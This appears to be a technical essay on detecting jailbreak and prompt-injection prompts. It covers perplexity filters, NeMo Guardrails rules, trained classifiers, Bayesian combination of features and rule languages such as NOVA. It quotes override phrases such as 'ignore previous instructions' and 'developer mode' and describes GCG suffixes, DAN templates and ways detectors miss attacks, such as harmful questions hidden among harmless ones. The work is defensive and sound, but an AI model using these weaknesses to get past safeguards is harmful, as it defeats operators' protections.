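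Perplexity is much less useful against jailbreak templates, because people write them in fluent prose. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, although they studied instructions hidden in emails, not jailbreaks. At a 1% false-positive rate, a perplexity filter caught 69% to 75% of gibberish attacks and none of the attacks from two methods that write readable text. They also warn that harmless computer code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity.

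### The two heuristics in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documentation describes two perplexity-based rules in NeMo Guardrails, a library developers use to put checks around a language model. Both rules compute perplexity with GPT-2 large, an older and fairly small model.

The first rule divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. Low perplexity raises the score, so the rule flags long, fluent text, such as a human-written template. NVIDIA, however, introduces the rules by saying that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity.

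The default threshold is the average score of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data, which came from several sources including JailbreakChat and ToxicChat. A few very high scores raise that average, and half of the jailbreaks score below 47.32. At this threshold, the rule detects 31.19% of jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 7.44%. No other threshold would separate the two groups cleanly, because a quarter of the jailbreaks score below 12.90, a quarter of the other prompts score above 18.78, and the highest score, 3,418.62, belongs to a prompt that isn't a jailbreak.

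At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the precision is very low:

(0.001 × 0.3119) ÷ (0.001 × 0.3119 + 0.999 × 0.0744) ≈ 0.4%

Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 of them jailbreaks, the rule would flag 31 jailbreaks and about 7,430 ordinary prompts. When NVIDIA's staff read the false positives, they found some mislabeled prompts and many that resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The furniture shop's 600-word prompt is of this kind, and at roughly 3,600 characters it would exceed the threshold if its perplexity were 40 or less. NVIDIA considers the rule generally safe for applications that only answer simple questions, where users have little reason to send long instructions.

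The second rule applies to prompts of more than 20 words. It computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately and flags the prompt if either is above 1,845.65. It caught 49 of 50 prompts containing GCG strings, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so that result follows from this choice and doesn't predict how well the rule would detect new ones.

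The rule's precision would be about 71% if one prompt in 1,000 contained a GCG string, but about 2% if one in 100,000 did. The rule would miss most human-written jailbreak templates.

NVIDIA intends both rules for English and expects many more false positives on other languages and on code. When the rules run on a separate server, each check takes about 0.1 seconds with a graphics processor and two seconds without one. If that server fails, the library lets every prompt through and returns no error, so an operator who doesn't monitor the server could lose the protection without noticing.

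### Trained classifiers

A developer trains a classifier on prompts labeled as jailbreaks or ordinary requests. Training finds whatever features separate the two groups, so the developer doesn't have to choose phrases or measurements in advance. The classifier normally outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold for flagging a prompt.

Galinkin and Sablotny's best detector was a random forest on embeddings, and NVIDIA offers it as a third, model-based check in NeMo Guardrails. An embedding model first turns the prompt into 768 numbers. A decision tree then asks a series of questions about them, such as whether the 212th number is above a certain value, until it reaches a verdict. The forest has 100 such trees, each grown from a random part of the training data, and combines their verdicts into one score. Its results varied greatly between test sets:

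| Test set | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth of the training collection | 78% | 0.9% |
| JailbreakHub | 96% | 0.4% |
| ToxicChat | 19% | 0.2% |

Although the researchers describe JailbreakHub as the most realistic of the three, the detector had probably seen many of its prompts before, because both JailbreakHub and most of the training data come from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The 78% is a fairer estimate for similar prompts, and the ToxicChat result suggests the detector misses most jailbreaks from a different source. The choice of embedding made a large difference on ToxicChat. With another embedding model, a random forest caught 70% of the jailbreaks, but its false-positive rate rose to 4.6%.

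The model card for the released detector, NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, repeats the JailbreakHub figures and also reports that false positives and false negatives each make up less than 1% of evaluated examples. This is consistent with missing 4% of the jailbreaks, because jailbreaks make up only about 9% of that dataset. An operator who wants to know how many attacks will get through needs the 4% miss rate.

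Other classifiers use the words themselves. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* compares several, using the 2023 collections. One group used word frequencies, with extra weight for words that are common in one prompt and rare in the rest. The best of these detected 95.7% of jailbreaks. Classifiers that used embeddings from BERT, a small language model, detected between 73% and 81%. BERT itself, fine-tuned for the task, detected 98.3%.

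Simple word counts did better than general-purpose embeddings, perhaps because old templates repeat the same distinctive words. The researchers split the prompts at random, which may have put variants of one template in both the training and test sets and raised all the scores. They also withheld one type of jailbreak at a time from training and still caught between 92% and 100% of that type. But most of the type labels came from another classifier that was just over 80% accurate, so the training data probably still included some examples of the withheld type.

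A fine-tuned detector can be accurate enough for a low base rate, at least on familiar templates. Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters on one month of data. Without retraining, it caught 95.8% of later jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives a precision of about 49%, compared with 0.4% for NVIDIA's length rule. The two teams used different data, but that is very unlikely to account for such a large gap. However, about 3,000 of the benchmark's 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 templates with different payloads, so much of the task was recognising templates the detector had already seen.

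### What current classifiers have learned

Two classifiers from 2026 have results on WildJailbreak, a test set from Jiang and colleagues with 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, all written in the style of jailbreaks. *CT0* (2026) describes a small classifier that takes about 8 milliseconds per prompt. It caught 88.9% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14 of the 210 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Sending the uncertain third of the prompts to a slower model raised these rates to 94.4% and 14.8%. Lowering the fast classifier's threshold instead had almost the same effect, raising them to 95.5% and 16.2%. AprielGuard, another recent classifier, caught 96% of the harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 31%, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026).

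These false-positive rates are much higher than they would be on everyday questions, because every harmless prompt in the set resembles an attack, but they suggest that the classifiers respond to structure. Waibl and colleagues found the same thing across several datasets. The five dedicated detectors they tested had a median false-positive rate of 50.4% on harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose language models asked whether the prompt was harmful. Waibl and colleagues count these flags as errors because they were testing for harmful intent, not for jailbreak templates.

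A classifier that relies on structure is likely to miss harmful prompts whose structure looks innocent. Waibl and colleagues hid harmful questions in lists of harmless questions and answers. PIGuard, a prompt injection detector, and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard each caught fewer than 7% of these prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 92%, but it also flagged many lists that were entirely harmless. General-purpose models often did better on jailbreaks overall, but almost all of them took more than half a second per prompt, while most of the dedicated systems took less.

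Classifiers recognise combinations and rewordings that nobody wrote a rule for, but their output explains much less. A regular expression returns the phrase it matched, whereas NVIDIA's random forest returns a label and a score computed from 768 numbers, none of which corresponds to a named feature. A reviewer can't tell from the score whether the detector responded to a ban on refusals, a character name or something irrelevant.

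A detector may rely on signals unrelated to whether a prompt is harmful. In a related test of filters for harmful content, Waibl and colleagues became suspicious when a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than the other systems did. A different Mistral model had written some of those prompts. When another company's model paraphrased them, the Mistral detector's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. The researchers concluded that the detector had partly been recognising the writing style of Mistral models. A jailbreak classifier could pick up a similar clue from any dataset in which one program wrote or edited the attacks.

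Restricting a classifier's inputs can make its decisions easier to explain. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) uses a language model to score each message on four linguistic features and gives the classifier only those scores. Of the seven types of classifier tested, a random forest did best. A reviewer can see which scores were unusual, although each score is itself a language model's assessment.

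## Why several features together are stronger evidence than one

One structural feature is rarely enough to identify a jailbreak prompt, because the same feature turns up in ordinary prompts, which are far more numerous. A points system may belong to a DAN prompt or to a quiz. The argument for checking several features at once has three premises:

1. Each feature is more common in jailbreak prompts than in ordinary ones.
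2. Jailbreak prompts often contain several of the features at once.
3. Ordinary prompts that contain one of the features seldom contain the others.

If all three premises hold, a prompt with several features is much more likely to be a jailbreak than a prompt with only one. Jiang and colleagues report an average of more than six tactics per jailbreak prompt, which supports the premise about jailbreaks. The premise about ordinary prompts is harder to check, and the furniture shop's complaint prompt is a counterexample.

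### Likelihood ratios and odds

The likelihood ratio of a feature is how many times more often it occurs in jailbreak prompts than in ordinary ones:

likelihood ratio = share of jailbreak prompts with the feature ÷ share of ordinary prompts with the feature

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the feature is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against a jailbreak. For a whole detector, the ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. It is 958 for Piet and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama detector and about 4 for NVIDIA's length rule.

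Bayes' rule gives the effect of this evidence. Its simplest form uses odds, the number of jailbreaks for each ordinary prompt:

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the odds start at 1 to 999. A feature that is 40 times as common in jailbreaks as in ordinary prompts raises them to 40 to 999, so only 3.9% of the prompts it flags are jailbreaks. For most flagged prompts to be jailbreaks, the feature has to be more than 999 times as common in them. Even a feature present in every jailbreak would have to appear in fewer than about one ordinary prompt in 1,000. A whole sentence from a known template can meet that standard, but stock phrases, personas and labels mostly can't on their own.

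For two features, the detector applies the rule twice. The ratio for the second update has to come from prompts that already have the first feature:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among prompts with A

A feature's likelihood ratio is how often it appears in jailbreak prompts divided by how often it appears in ordinary prompts. The ratio for features A and B together is always A's ratio multiplied by B's ratio among prompts that contain A. This rule is easier to use if the features are independent within each class, meaning that jailbreak prompts with A contain B as often as other jailbreak prompts do, and the same holds among ordinary prompts. B's ratio is then the same with or without A, so multiplying the two separate ratios gives the combined ratio. Their logarithms add, which is why many detectors give each feature a number of points and sum them.

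### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. One prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and the detector looks for three features.

| Feature | Jailbreak prompts | Ordinary prompts | Likelihood ratio | Precision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a points system | 40% | 1% | 40 | 3.9% |
| B: a speaker name that must begin every answer | 60% | 3% | 20 | 2.0% |
| C: an order never to break character | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1.0% |

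Each of the three features is weak evidence alone. If they are independent within each class, a prompt with all three has a likelihood ratio of 40 × 20 × 10 = 8,000. The odds become 8,000 to 999, or about 8 to 1, and the precision is 89%. The same calculation in base-10 logarithms adds 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0 to a starting value of −3.0, giving 0.9, and 10 to the power 0.9 is about 8.

A detector can combine the features in several ways. The weighted rule in the table gives two points for A and one each for B and C, and flags a prompt with at least three points. It therefore flags only prompts that have A and at least one of the others.

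| Rule | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one feature | 88% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| At least two | 50% | 0.23% | 18% |
| Weighted, three points or more | 32% | 0.08% | 29% |
| All three | 12% | 0.0015% | 89% |

In a million prompts, 1,000 of them jailbreaks, flagging every prompt with at least one of the three features would catch 880 jailbreaks and about 87,600 ordinary prompts. Requiring two features would cut the false flags to about 2,270 and still catch 500 jailbreaks. Requiring all three would leave 15 false flags but catch 120 jailbreaks. An operator might therefore use a single feature to choose prompts for a second check, and require all three for automatic refusals.

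As the list of features grows, a rule that flags prompts with any one feature can only produce more false positives, and a rule that requires all of them can only catch fewer jailbreaks. A rule that requires at least two gradually becomes less strict. With 20 independent features, each in 3% of ordinary prompts, about 12% of ordinary prompts would have two or more by chance, so the required number has to rise as the list gets longer.

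### The best rule for a given false-positive rate

Suppose an operator decides what share of ordinary prompts it is willing to flag. It can then compute the likelihood ratio of all the observed features together and flag each prompt whose ratio is above a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, shows that no other rule with the same false-positive rate catches more jailbreaks.

Missing features also count as evidence. In the example, C is absent from 50% of jailbreaks and 95% of ordinary prompts, so its absence has a ratio of 0.53, which roughly halves the odds. The ratio is 421 for a prompt with A and B but not C, 165 for one with A and C but not B, and 121 for one with B and C but not A. No prompt with only one feature has a ratio above 9.

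Every pair is therefore stronger evidence than any single feature, so the at-least-two rule is the best available at its false-positive rate, but this only happens to be true for the numbers in this example. Suppose the detector also looked for a sentence copied from the DAN prompt, with a ratio of 20,000. That sentence alone would give a precision of 95%, but the at-least-two rule would let through a prompt that contained it and no other feature. Unless the features are about equally strong, it is better to weight them than to count them.

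To apply the lemma exactly, a developer would need to know how often each combination of features occurs in each class. Three features have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and most of those would never appear in the data. Assuming the features are independent reduces the task to estimating 40 numbers, two for each feature, which makes the assumption attractive even when it is doubtful.

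### When ordinary prompts share the features

A, B and C are probably not independent, because a harmless role-play game could easily have all three. It may award points, have the model speak as a named character and tell it to stay in that role. Suppose such games make all three features occur together in 0.1% of ordinary prompts, while each feature remains as common as before. The combination is then about 67 times as common as the 0.0015% expected if the features were independent.

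The ratio for all three falls from 8,000 to 120, and the precision from 89% to about 11%. A still contributes a factor of 40, but B and C together now add only a factor of 3, instead of 200, because one in ten ordinary prompts with the points system also has the other two features.

The all-three rule can even become worse than the at-least-two rule. If the features remain independent in all the other ordinary prompts, the at-least-two rule has a precision of about 14%, which is higher than that of the all-three rule, and it catches four times as many jailbreaks. A prompt with A and B but not C is then stronger evidence of a jailbreak than a prompt with all three, because the full set is typical of a game. A system that only adds positive points can't represent this, since a third feature always raises the total.

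Dependence between features in jailbreaks has the opposite effect. People copy templates whole, so features from the same template tend to appear together. If every jailbreak with A also had B and C, the all-three rule would catch 40% of jailbreaks instead of 12%, and its precision would be about 29% even with the role-play games in the traffic. A combination of features is good evidence of a jailbreak when it is much more common in jailbreaks than in ordinary prompts, whether or not the features are independent.

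Prompt length is another likely cause of dependence. A 3,000-word prompt has more room for a label, a capitalised warning and a stock phrase than a one-line question, so long ordinary prompts will tend to contain several features. Dividing the number of matches by the number of words reduces this effect. A rule can also require the features to appear close together.

### Measuring dependence and avoiding double counting

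To measure dependence, a developer can compare how often two features occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

co-occurrence ratio = share of prompts with both ÷ (share with A × share with B)

A value of 1 means the markers are independent. The developer has to calculate it separately for jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. In a mixed sample, any two good markers will seem associated simply because both are common in the jailbreaks.

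Measuring how often a rare combination occurs takes a lot of data. In the example, 10,000 ordinary prompts would be enough to reveal the problem, because role-play games would produce about ten prompts with all three features, compared with the 0.15 expected if the features were independent. Ruling out such a problem takes many more prompts. If a combination never appears in n prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 0.0015% would therefore take around 200,000 ordinary prompts with no matches. These prompts should come from the service's own traffic, because a sample without role-play games would miss the matches they produce.

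A developer can often avoid multiplying ratios by testing the combined rule as a single feature. If the rule flags only prompts with all three features, the share of ordinary prompts it flags is its false-positive rate, which already accounts for any dependence between the features.

The most obvious dependence is between markers that mean nearly the same thing. For example, "developer mode" and "mode enabled", both keywords from Shen and colleagues' "Advanced" group, are likely to come from the same sentence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each phrase occurs in 20% of jailbreaks and 0.1% of ordinary prompts, and that they always occur together. Each has a ratio of 200. Multiplying the two ratios gives 40,000, which implies a precision of 98%, but the second phrase adds no information, so the true precision is about 17%. The simplest remedy is to group such phrases and count the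 group once, no matter how many of them match.

Web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites, have a similar problem. CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes a rule set in which a critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. More than 50 of the rules concern SQL injection, a common attack on databases, so one such attack can easily score 15, 20 or more, while a rare attack covered by a single rule scores only 5. The total therefore partly reflects how many rules people have written about an attack. If an operator raised the threshold to 10 to reduce false alarms, the firewall would still block most database attacks but would miss the rare one, which is why CRS recommends a threshold of 5. A jailbreak detector with 30 phrases from DAN and one pattern for imitation chat-role markers would have the same bias.

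### Features that mean something only together

Adding log-ratios works when each feature is evidence on its own. Sometimes two features are evidence only in combination, which statisticians call an interaction.

Two features can be evidence of a jailbreak together even if neither is on its own. A language teacher might ask for two labelled answers, one formal and one informal, and someone planning a dinner might write that the guests have "no restrictions" on what they eat. A jailbreak template may combine these features by asking for one normal answer and one with no restrictions. Suppose each feature occurs in 10% of jailbreaks and 10% of ordinary prompts, so each has a ratio of 1. If the two always occur together in jailbreaks but are independent in ordinary prompts, the combination occurs in 10% of jailbreaks and 1% of ordinary prompts, a ratio of 10. A detector that scored each feature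 only by its own ratio would give both zero points and miss this evidence.

A rule in Nabeel's *SYARA (Super YARA)* (2025) looks for web pages that combine invisible text, such as text with a font size of zero, with an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Web designers hide text for many ordinary reasons, and a page about prompt injection may quote such an instruction openly, but a page that hides the instruction is much more suspicious. Nabeel added the invisibility condition to avoid flagging educational pages and prompt libraries, but gives no error rates.

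*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. It extracts one activation pattern that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another that separates jailbreak prompts from plainly harmful ones. The detector flags a prompt only if both patterns are present. It doesn't flag a direct request for bomb-making instructions, which shows only the harmful pattern, but the model would normally refuse that request anyway. A jailbreak template around a harmless question should also pass, although a structural detector would be right to flag it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a follow-up that tries to break and rebuild the method, describes it as an AND-gate, after the circuit that gives an output only when both inputs are on.

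### Writing the rules as Boolean conditions

A Boolean condition joins yes-or-no checks with "and", "or" and "not". *NOVA*, by the developer fr0gger, is an open-source tool for writing such conditions about prompts, with a layout borrowed from YARA, a rule language for finding malware. A NOVA rule can contain three kinds of check:

- Keywords are exact phrases or regular expressions.
- Semantic patterns are example sentences. The check succeeds if the prompt's similarity to the sentence reaches a threshold, such as 0.6.
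- Model checks are questions for a language model, such as whether the prompt is trying to bypass safety rules.

A final line, the condition, combines the results. If the keywords of one rule were the three features in the worked example, the four rules in the table would have these conditions:

```
any of keywords.*
2 of keywords.*
keywords.$a and (keywords.$b or keywords.$c)
all of keywords.*
```

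The sample rule in fr0gger's introduction joins a keyword, a semantic pattern and a model check with "or". The sample in Nova-Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection*, the official set of shared rules, also uses "or" and accepts any one of its keywords. Both rules flag a prompt when a single check matches, so each check adds its own false positives. According to comments in the code of *skill-veil-core 0.2.0*, a separate program that reads NOVA rules, NOVA supports "2 of" conditions, which require two matches, but the published rules don't use them. In the worked example, a "2 of" rule had the best balance between catches and false flags.

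Requiring "any one" match makes sense when the checks are different ways of finding the same thing. A regular expression for "ignore previous instructions" and a semantic pattern for the same sentence detect nearly the same thing, so a match on both is only slightly better evidence than a match on one. Requiring both would miss the rewordings that only the semantic pattern can find. "And" is more useful between checks for different things. Nabeel's web page rule uses both operators, requiring hidden text and any one of four checks for the instruction. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) recommends rules of the form "A or (B and C)", which permit C when it occurs alone. Its example rule for phishing applies if a model is creating content and that content tells someone to click a link, grant access or give personal information, because either condition alone would match much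 ordinary office work.

Whether a rule requires all of its checks to match or only one also affects how much computation it needs. *SYARA (Super YARA)* runs string searches first, then similarity checks, classifiers and language models, and stops as soon as the result is certain. When all checks must match, one failed string search is enough to rule out a match, so most ordinary prompts never reach the language model. When any one match is enough, nearly every ordinary prompt reaches it, because the program can't rule out a match until every check has failed.

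An all-of rule is also easy to disable by accident, because one faulty check disables the whole rule. The hidden-text pattern in Nabeel's documentation, as printed, requires a letter, digit or underscore immediately after a closing quotation mark, where HTML normally has a space or an angle bracket, so the rule would almost never flag anything. To prevent a similar failure, *skill-veil-core* reports an error if a condition refers to a check that doesn't exist, instead of treating the check as not matched.

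A rule also needs a defined window of text in which its features must occur. GAVEL checks each token of a model's output for elements such as making a threat, and Rozenfeld and colleagues usually combine the results over the whole conversation. In 54% of the malicious dialogues they detected, at least one token showed several elements at once. In the rest, the elements appeared only on separate tokens, so a wide window is necessary. In a long conversation, however, unrelated features are also more likely to appear together in a wide window.

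### Cloudflare's combined conditions

Other evidence can come from outside the prompt's structure. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* documentation describes a score from 1 to 99 for prompts passing through the company's network, where a low score means a likely attack. Customers write their own conditions, and the documentation advises them to combine the score with other fields to reduce false positives. It gives these examples, among others:

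| Condition for blocking | Injection score must be below |
|---|---|
| Injection score alone | 20 |
| The sender is also probably a bot | 30 |
| The prompt also contains personal data | 40 |

The limit is looser when the rule also requires a second signal, which makes sense because that signal can make up for weaker evidence from the score. If the limit stayed at 20, requiring the second signal could only reduce the number of attacks caught.

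Cloudflare gives no figures for the improvement, which will depend on the customer's traffic. The furniture shop's prompts contain customers' complaints, which often include names and addresses. If nearly every ordinary prompt contains personal data, that signal has a ratio of about 1. Requiring it then only loosens the limit from 20 to 40, which adds false positives. The bot signal would be no better if the shop's own software sent the prompts. Cloudflare sensibly advises customers to log matches first, read the flagged prompts and adjust the limit before blocking.

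### Weighted scores and logistic regression

Weights let several weak signals add up without counting each one as much as a strong signal. LevelBlue's *Advanced Topic of the Week Traditional vs. Anomaly Scoring Detection Modes* argues that one low-severity firewall alert may not justify blocking a request, but several together could. At the threshold CRS recommends, either one critical match or a warning plus a notice is enough to block a request.

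Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026), in *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, use a weighted sum of eight features to detect jailbreak prompts. For each category of attack, a program tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the most accurate set. The score for role-play attacks is

0.7 × similarity to a known jailbreak persona + 0.3 × number of phrases about breaking ethical rules

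and the threshold is 0.65. A prompt without such phrases needs a similarity of 0.93, but one phrase lowers the requirement to 0.5. The phrase and the persona support each other, as the argument for combining features predicts.

Most of the other categories barely combine features. Three of the five put all their weight on one feature, and their thresholds are so low that a single match is enough. For example, the obfuscation score is the fraction of three tricks that the program finds in a prompt, so one trick scores 0.33, which is above the threshold of 0.30. One of the tricks is a word of three or more capital letters, so by the published formula, any prompt that mentions NASA would count as an attack. Onitiju and Vakilinia report false positives on only 3% of technical documents, which usually contain many such abbreviations, so their working system probably differs from the formula.

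Logistic regression is a more systematic way to choose weights. It models the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

log-odds of a jailbreak = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Training finds the weights w that make the labels in the training data most probable. If the features are independent within each class, the weights can be calculated from the likelihood ratios. In the worked example, the presence of A multiplies the odds by 40 and its absence by 0.61. The odds are therefore 66 times as high with A as without it, and A's weight is the natural logarithm of 66, or 4.2.

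Training sets all the weights together, which is an advantage over multiplying separate ratios. Two phrases that always occur together will share the weight that one of them would have had, so the model doesn't count the same evidence twice. It still can't represent an interaction unless the developer adds a term for the pair, such as x₁ × x₂. Without that term, a model would learn weights of zero for labelled answers and "no restrictions". Adding a term for every pair of 20 features adds 190 weights, which require more training data. Decision trees can find some interactions without the developer listing them.

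*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* compares these approaches on four features of medical students' messages, including professionalism and medical relevance. Logistic regression had an F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, of 0.770. A random forest, which can use interactions between features, scored 0.781, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent, scored 0.779. These differences are too small to favour any of the three, because the test had only 281 messages. The study also counts unprofessional and off-topic messages as jailbreaks, so the result may not carry over to templates. Still, the result suggests that a simple sum can be adequate when the features are well chosen.

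The constant w₀ depends on the base rate in the training data, so a developer has to correct it before reading the output as a probability. In the benchmark of Piet and colleagues, 16.6% of prompts are jailbreaks, so the starting odds are about 200 times higher than they would be at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A model trained on that benchmark might give a prompt a 99% probability of being a jailbreak. In traffic with the lower base rate, dividing the odds by 200 reduces that probability to about 33%.

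## What experiments show about combining features

If the argument for combining features is right, a detector that uses several features should do better than one that uses only the best of them. Testing this requires scores for both detectors on the same prompts, at comparable false-positive rates. Few studies report both. Some give only the combined score, which may be high because one feature is very good. Others change the features and the type of classifier at the same time.

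### Perplexity and length

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG, a program that appends a gibberish suffix to a harmful request. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven other sources, and computed each prompt's perplexity with GPT-2.

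One detector flagged every prompt above a perplexity threshold. The other was a gradient-boosted classifier that used both perplexity and length in tokens. This kind of classifier builds many small decision trees in turn, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The researchers compared the two by F2, a score that combines precision with the true-positive rate and gives more weight to the latter:

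F2 = (5 × precision × true-positive rate) ÷ (4 × precision + true-positive rate)

Written as counts, this is

F2 = (5 × attacks caught) ÷ (5 × attacks caught + 4 × attacks missed + false alarms)

so one missed attack costs as much as four false alarms. F1 would weight them equally. Alon and Kamfonas chose F2 because they considered it worse to miss a real attack than to reject a harmless request.

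The best perplexity threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2%, and the classifier that used both perplexity and length scored 94.2%. Length helps because many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are only a word or a short phrase. A GCG prompt contains a full request and a long suffix, so it has high perplexity and is also fairly long. The classifier can let short high-perplexity prompts through and still flag the longer ones.

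The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, and its published F2 score implies about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. A lower threshold of 400 would also have caught nearly all the GCG attacks, but its F2 score of 83.3% implies about 260 false alarms, a rate of 1%. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a GCG suffix, precision would be about 9% for the threshold and more than 90% for the classifier.

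Some of this gain may have come from the classifier and not from length. A single threshold can only flag every prompt above a given perplexity, whereas decision trees can also set an upper limit, which would be useful here because some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas didn't train the same classifier on perplexity alone, which would have separated the two effects. Two thirds of their ordinary prompts came from a single collection of instructions and only 4% from conversations with GPT-4. The false-positive rate could therefore be much higher in a chat service, where people send many short and misspelt messages.

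### Opposite ends of the perplexity scale

The classifier, which used perplexity and length, missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. These jailbreaks were long and fluent, and some ordinary prompts had similar length and perplexity. Only about 40 such jailbreaks were available for training, compared with more than 120,000 ordinary prompts. More examples would probably not have helped much, because no classifier can use these two features to separate groups of prompts that have the same perplexity and length.

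Machine-made suffixes have high perplexity and fluent templates have low perplexity, so a rule that flags high perplexity misses the templates. NVIDIA's ratio of length to perplexity flags long, fluent text instead.

How well perplexity detects jailbreaks varies even among human-written templates. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports the AUC for nine hand-crafted attacks on the chatbot Vicuna. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the jailbreak usually gets the lower score. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.97 for one version of an attack called prefix injection, 0.13 for another version, and 0.43 for "Dev Mode v2". A detector could reverse the test for templates with low values, but it would first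 have to identify the template.

### Four ratings of medical students' messages

Using more features doesn't by itself show that combining them helped. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* uses data from 2-Sigma, a platform on which medical students interview a simulated patient. Six annotators rated 2,302 messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction (how far a message pulls the conversation off course). The researchers fine-tuned several small language models to predict the average ratings and kept the most accurate model for each feature.

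Seven types of classifier used the four predicted ratings to decide whether a message was a jailbreak attempt. The researchers tested them on 11 conversations kept out of training. The last column of the table shows the results when they trained and tested the same classifiers on the annotators' own ratings.

| Classifier | Precision | True-positive rate | F1, predicted ratings | F1, human ratings |
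|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 75% | 82% | 0.781 | 0.846 |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | 84% | 0.779 | 0.864 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 85% | 0.770 | 0.855 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 72% | 82% | 0.769 | 0.871 |
| XGBoost | 70% | 84% | 0.761 | 0.836 |
| LightGBM | 69% | 80% | 0.742 | 0.840 |
| Decision tree | 58% | 72% | 0.642 | 0.857 |

LightGBM and XGBoost are two versions of gradient boosting. A fuzzy decision tree replaces the sharp cut-offs of an ordinary tree with gradual ones.

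The study gives no score for any of the four features alone, so it can't show how much combining them improved detection. Medical relevance might account for nearly all of the performance, for example, because the study counts off-topic messages as jailbreaks.

The table suggests that the quality of the features mattered more than the method of combining them. With predicted ratings, all the classifiers except the single decision tree had F1 scores within 0.04 of each other. Replacing these with human ratings raised every score by at least 0.065, and the decision tree, which had been far behind, did as well as the rest.

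These results are too weak to justify refusing messages automatically. The figures imply that the test set had 61 jailbreak attempts and 220 other messages, and that the random forest wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 (a false-positive rate of about 8%). The researchers also used cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the development data and testing on the rest. This gave much higher F1 scores, about 0.91 for most classifiers. But the models that predict the ratings had already trained on the same conversations, so their predictions were probably more accurate than they would be on new ones.

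The missed messages reveal a limit in the features that changing the classifier would not remove. Some students politely asked the simulated patient for the answer they were supposed to work out. Others gave instructions that made no clinical sense, such as "Listen to his forehead". Both kinds of message can sound professional and relevant, so all four features tend to miss them. The researchers suggest adding features for clinical reasoning and for whether the student is following the exercise.

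### Many features from one signal

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) compared many features of a single measurement, entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. Entropy is low if the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and high if it spreads the probability over many. Perplexity instead depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

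The researchers used the logit lens to turn the activations at eight of a language model's layers into early predictions of the next token. The entropy of those predictions at each position in the prompt forms a trace, which can be summarised in many ways. The mean and the maximum describe its level. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions to measure how consistently entropy rises or falls through the prompt. Monotonicity is the share of steps from one position to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for the Llama and Qwen models and up for Gemma.

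The choice of summary made a large difference. On Llama, mean entropy distinguished AdvBench's harmful requests from ordinary ones in UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, with an AUC of 0.67, while monotonicity reached 0.97. Averaged over six pairs of datasets, monotonicity had an AUC of 0.94 on both Llama and Qwen but only 0.76 on Gemma, where Kendall's τ was slightly better at 0.80.

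Nikolenko and colleagues evaluated about 40 features per prompt, one at a time, and left combining them in a detector for future work, so their gain came from finding a better feature.

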